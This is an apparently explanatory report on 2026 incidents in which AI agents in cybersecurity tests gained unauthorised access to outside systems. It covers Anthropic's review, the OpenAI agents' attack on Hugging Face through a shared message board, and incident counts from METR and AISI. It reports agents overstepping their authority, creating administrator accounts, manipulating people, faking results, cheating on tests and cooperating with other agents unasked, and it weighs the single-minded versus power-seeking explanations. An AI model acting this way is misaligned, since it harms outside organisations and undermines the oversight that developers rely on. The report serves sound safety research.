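In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and it can't yet say when they understood that their actions were real. None tried to break out of the isolated test machines or attack AISI's systems.

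After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its old tests. At the end of July, it reported finding that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to PBS, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents dated from April.

Each model had a fictional scenario and instructions to find a secret hidden on another machine, in a test environment that Anthropic had meant to seal off. The models may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. If so, their behavior is less worrying than that of OpenAI's agents, many of which knew they were outside their task, but a mistaken attack is just as dangerous to people's systems.

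### How often agents exceed their authority

The available counts measure different things, and they have very different denominators.

| Source | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on the Hugging Face attack | About 700 agents that took part | Tens of thousands of agents launched |
| AISI | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs of one challenge |
| Fortune (2026), on Anthropic's review | 3 organisations breached | 141,006 test runs |
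| The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, on METR's collection | 44 incidents involving agents from major developers | Unknown |

Anthropic's figure is far lower than AISI's, but the two may not be comparable, because AISI gave every agent a route to the internet and many of Anthropic's runs may have offered none. A fair comparison would include only runs in which the agent could reach outsiders, since without that access it couldn't harm them, whatever its motives.

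In some of METR's 44 incidents, agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. Developers that search their records carefully will also report more incidents than those that don't.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR report, says that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Cheating on a test doesn't always mean exceeding one's authority, and counting only successful runs can raise the figure. For example, agents might cheat in 10 of 100 runs and succeed in 8 of those, while 42 of the 90 honest runs succeed. Cheating would then account for 16% of the successes but only 10% of all runs.

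All these cases come from tests, training, or collections that mix tests or training with other settings. AISI found no clear sign that agents outside tests were acting as its own agents had. Developers also put more restrictions on the models they sell. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that come with its coding product, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the records OpenAI tried it on.

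Those results are preliminary, and the company was reporting on its own product. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many incidents if enough people use the agents. For example, if agents overstepped in 2% of difficult tasks without the restrictions and 0.02% with them, a million such tasks would still produce 200 incidents every day if that many were run daily.

A developer that records everything its agents do could calculate how often they misbehave. OpenAI says it now monitors complete records of its internal use of Astra and similar models, including the models' written reasoning. Such monitoring would still miss some cases, and people have to act on what it finds. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't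 need to stop.

### Single-minded agents or early power-seekers

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls conduct like this "genie behavior". The name suggests an agent that fulfils a request with no regard for what the person would have wanted. AISI and OpenAI both favour a similar explanation, that agents overstep because they pursue an assigned task too single-mindedly.

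If that is right, agents should overstep most when permitted methods fail and lose interest in anything that stops being useful for the task. Much of the record fits this. Tasks that had never been solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the programs it had to attack. When the search found no connection, the agent seemed to lose interest.

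Single-mindedness doesn't as easily explain why agents sacrificed their own tasks for others. OpenAI thinks they learned during training that working with other agents brings rewards, then cooperated even when nobody had asked them to. A researcher who spoke to METR similarly suggested that training in collaboration led the agents to follow each other's requests. On either account, many agents had come to work for the success of the whole board, a goal no person had given them.

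The other reading is that these behaviours are early forms of power-seeking. If so, agents should gather more access than their tasks require, try to keep it, and protect it from people. Some evidence supports this reading. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote about making the group generally more capable. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

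Training may have encouraged this. In one task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the interface offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A habit that is rewarded in many unrelated tasks could spread to situations where the agent doesn't need extra access.

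Other evidence counts against a drive for power. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, most of those METR quotes waited or told the board that they had lost access, though one considered creating a new credential. Few agents seemed interested in hiding from humans, and METR reports none that sought control over people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

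The two readings differ less than they seem to. Omohundro's argument doesn't assume that an agent values power for its own sake, and an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is a small-scale example of the behavior it describes. Evidence that an agent was single-minded is therefore not reassuring in itself, because a more capable agent with the same motive could take much more.

The readings imply different behavior when an agent has an easy, permitted way to succeed. An agent that only wants to complete the task should ignore administrator credentials it happens to find, while one that has learned to value access should collect them anyway and perhaps keep them after the task is over. In some AISI runs, agents overstepped despite having a proper solution, which hints that they valued access, but they may have found the proper solution too difficult.

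The Hugging Face attack can't settle this, because many agents stopped before they could submit their work, and nobody saw what they would have done with their access after submitting it. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A direct test would give the same research model solvable tasks, leave unneeded credentials within reach and record what the model did after passing. OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it, so METR could not run it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.
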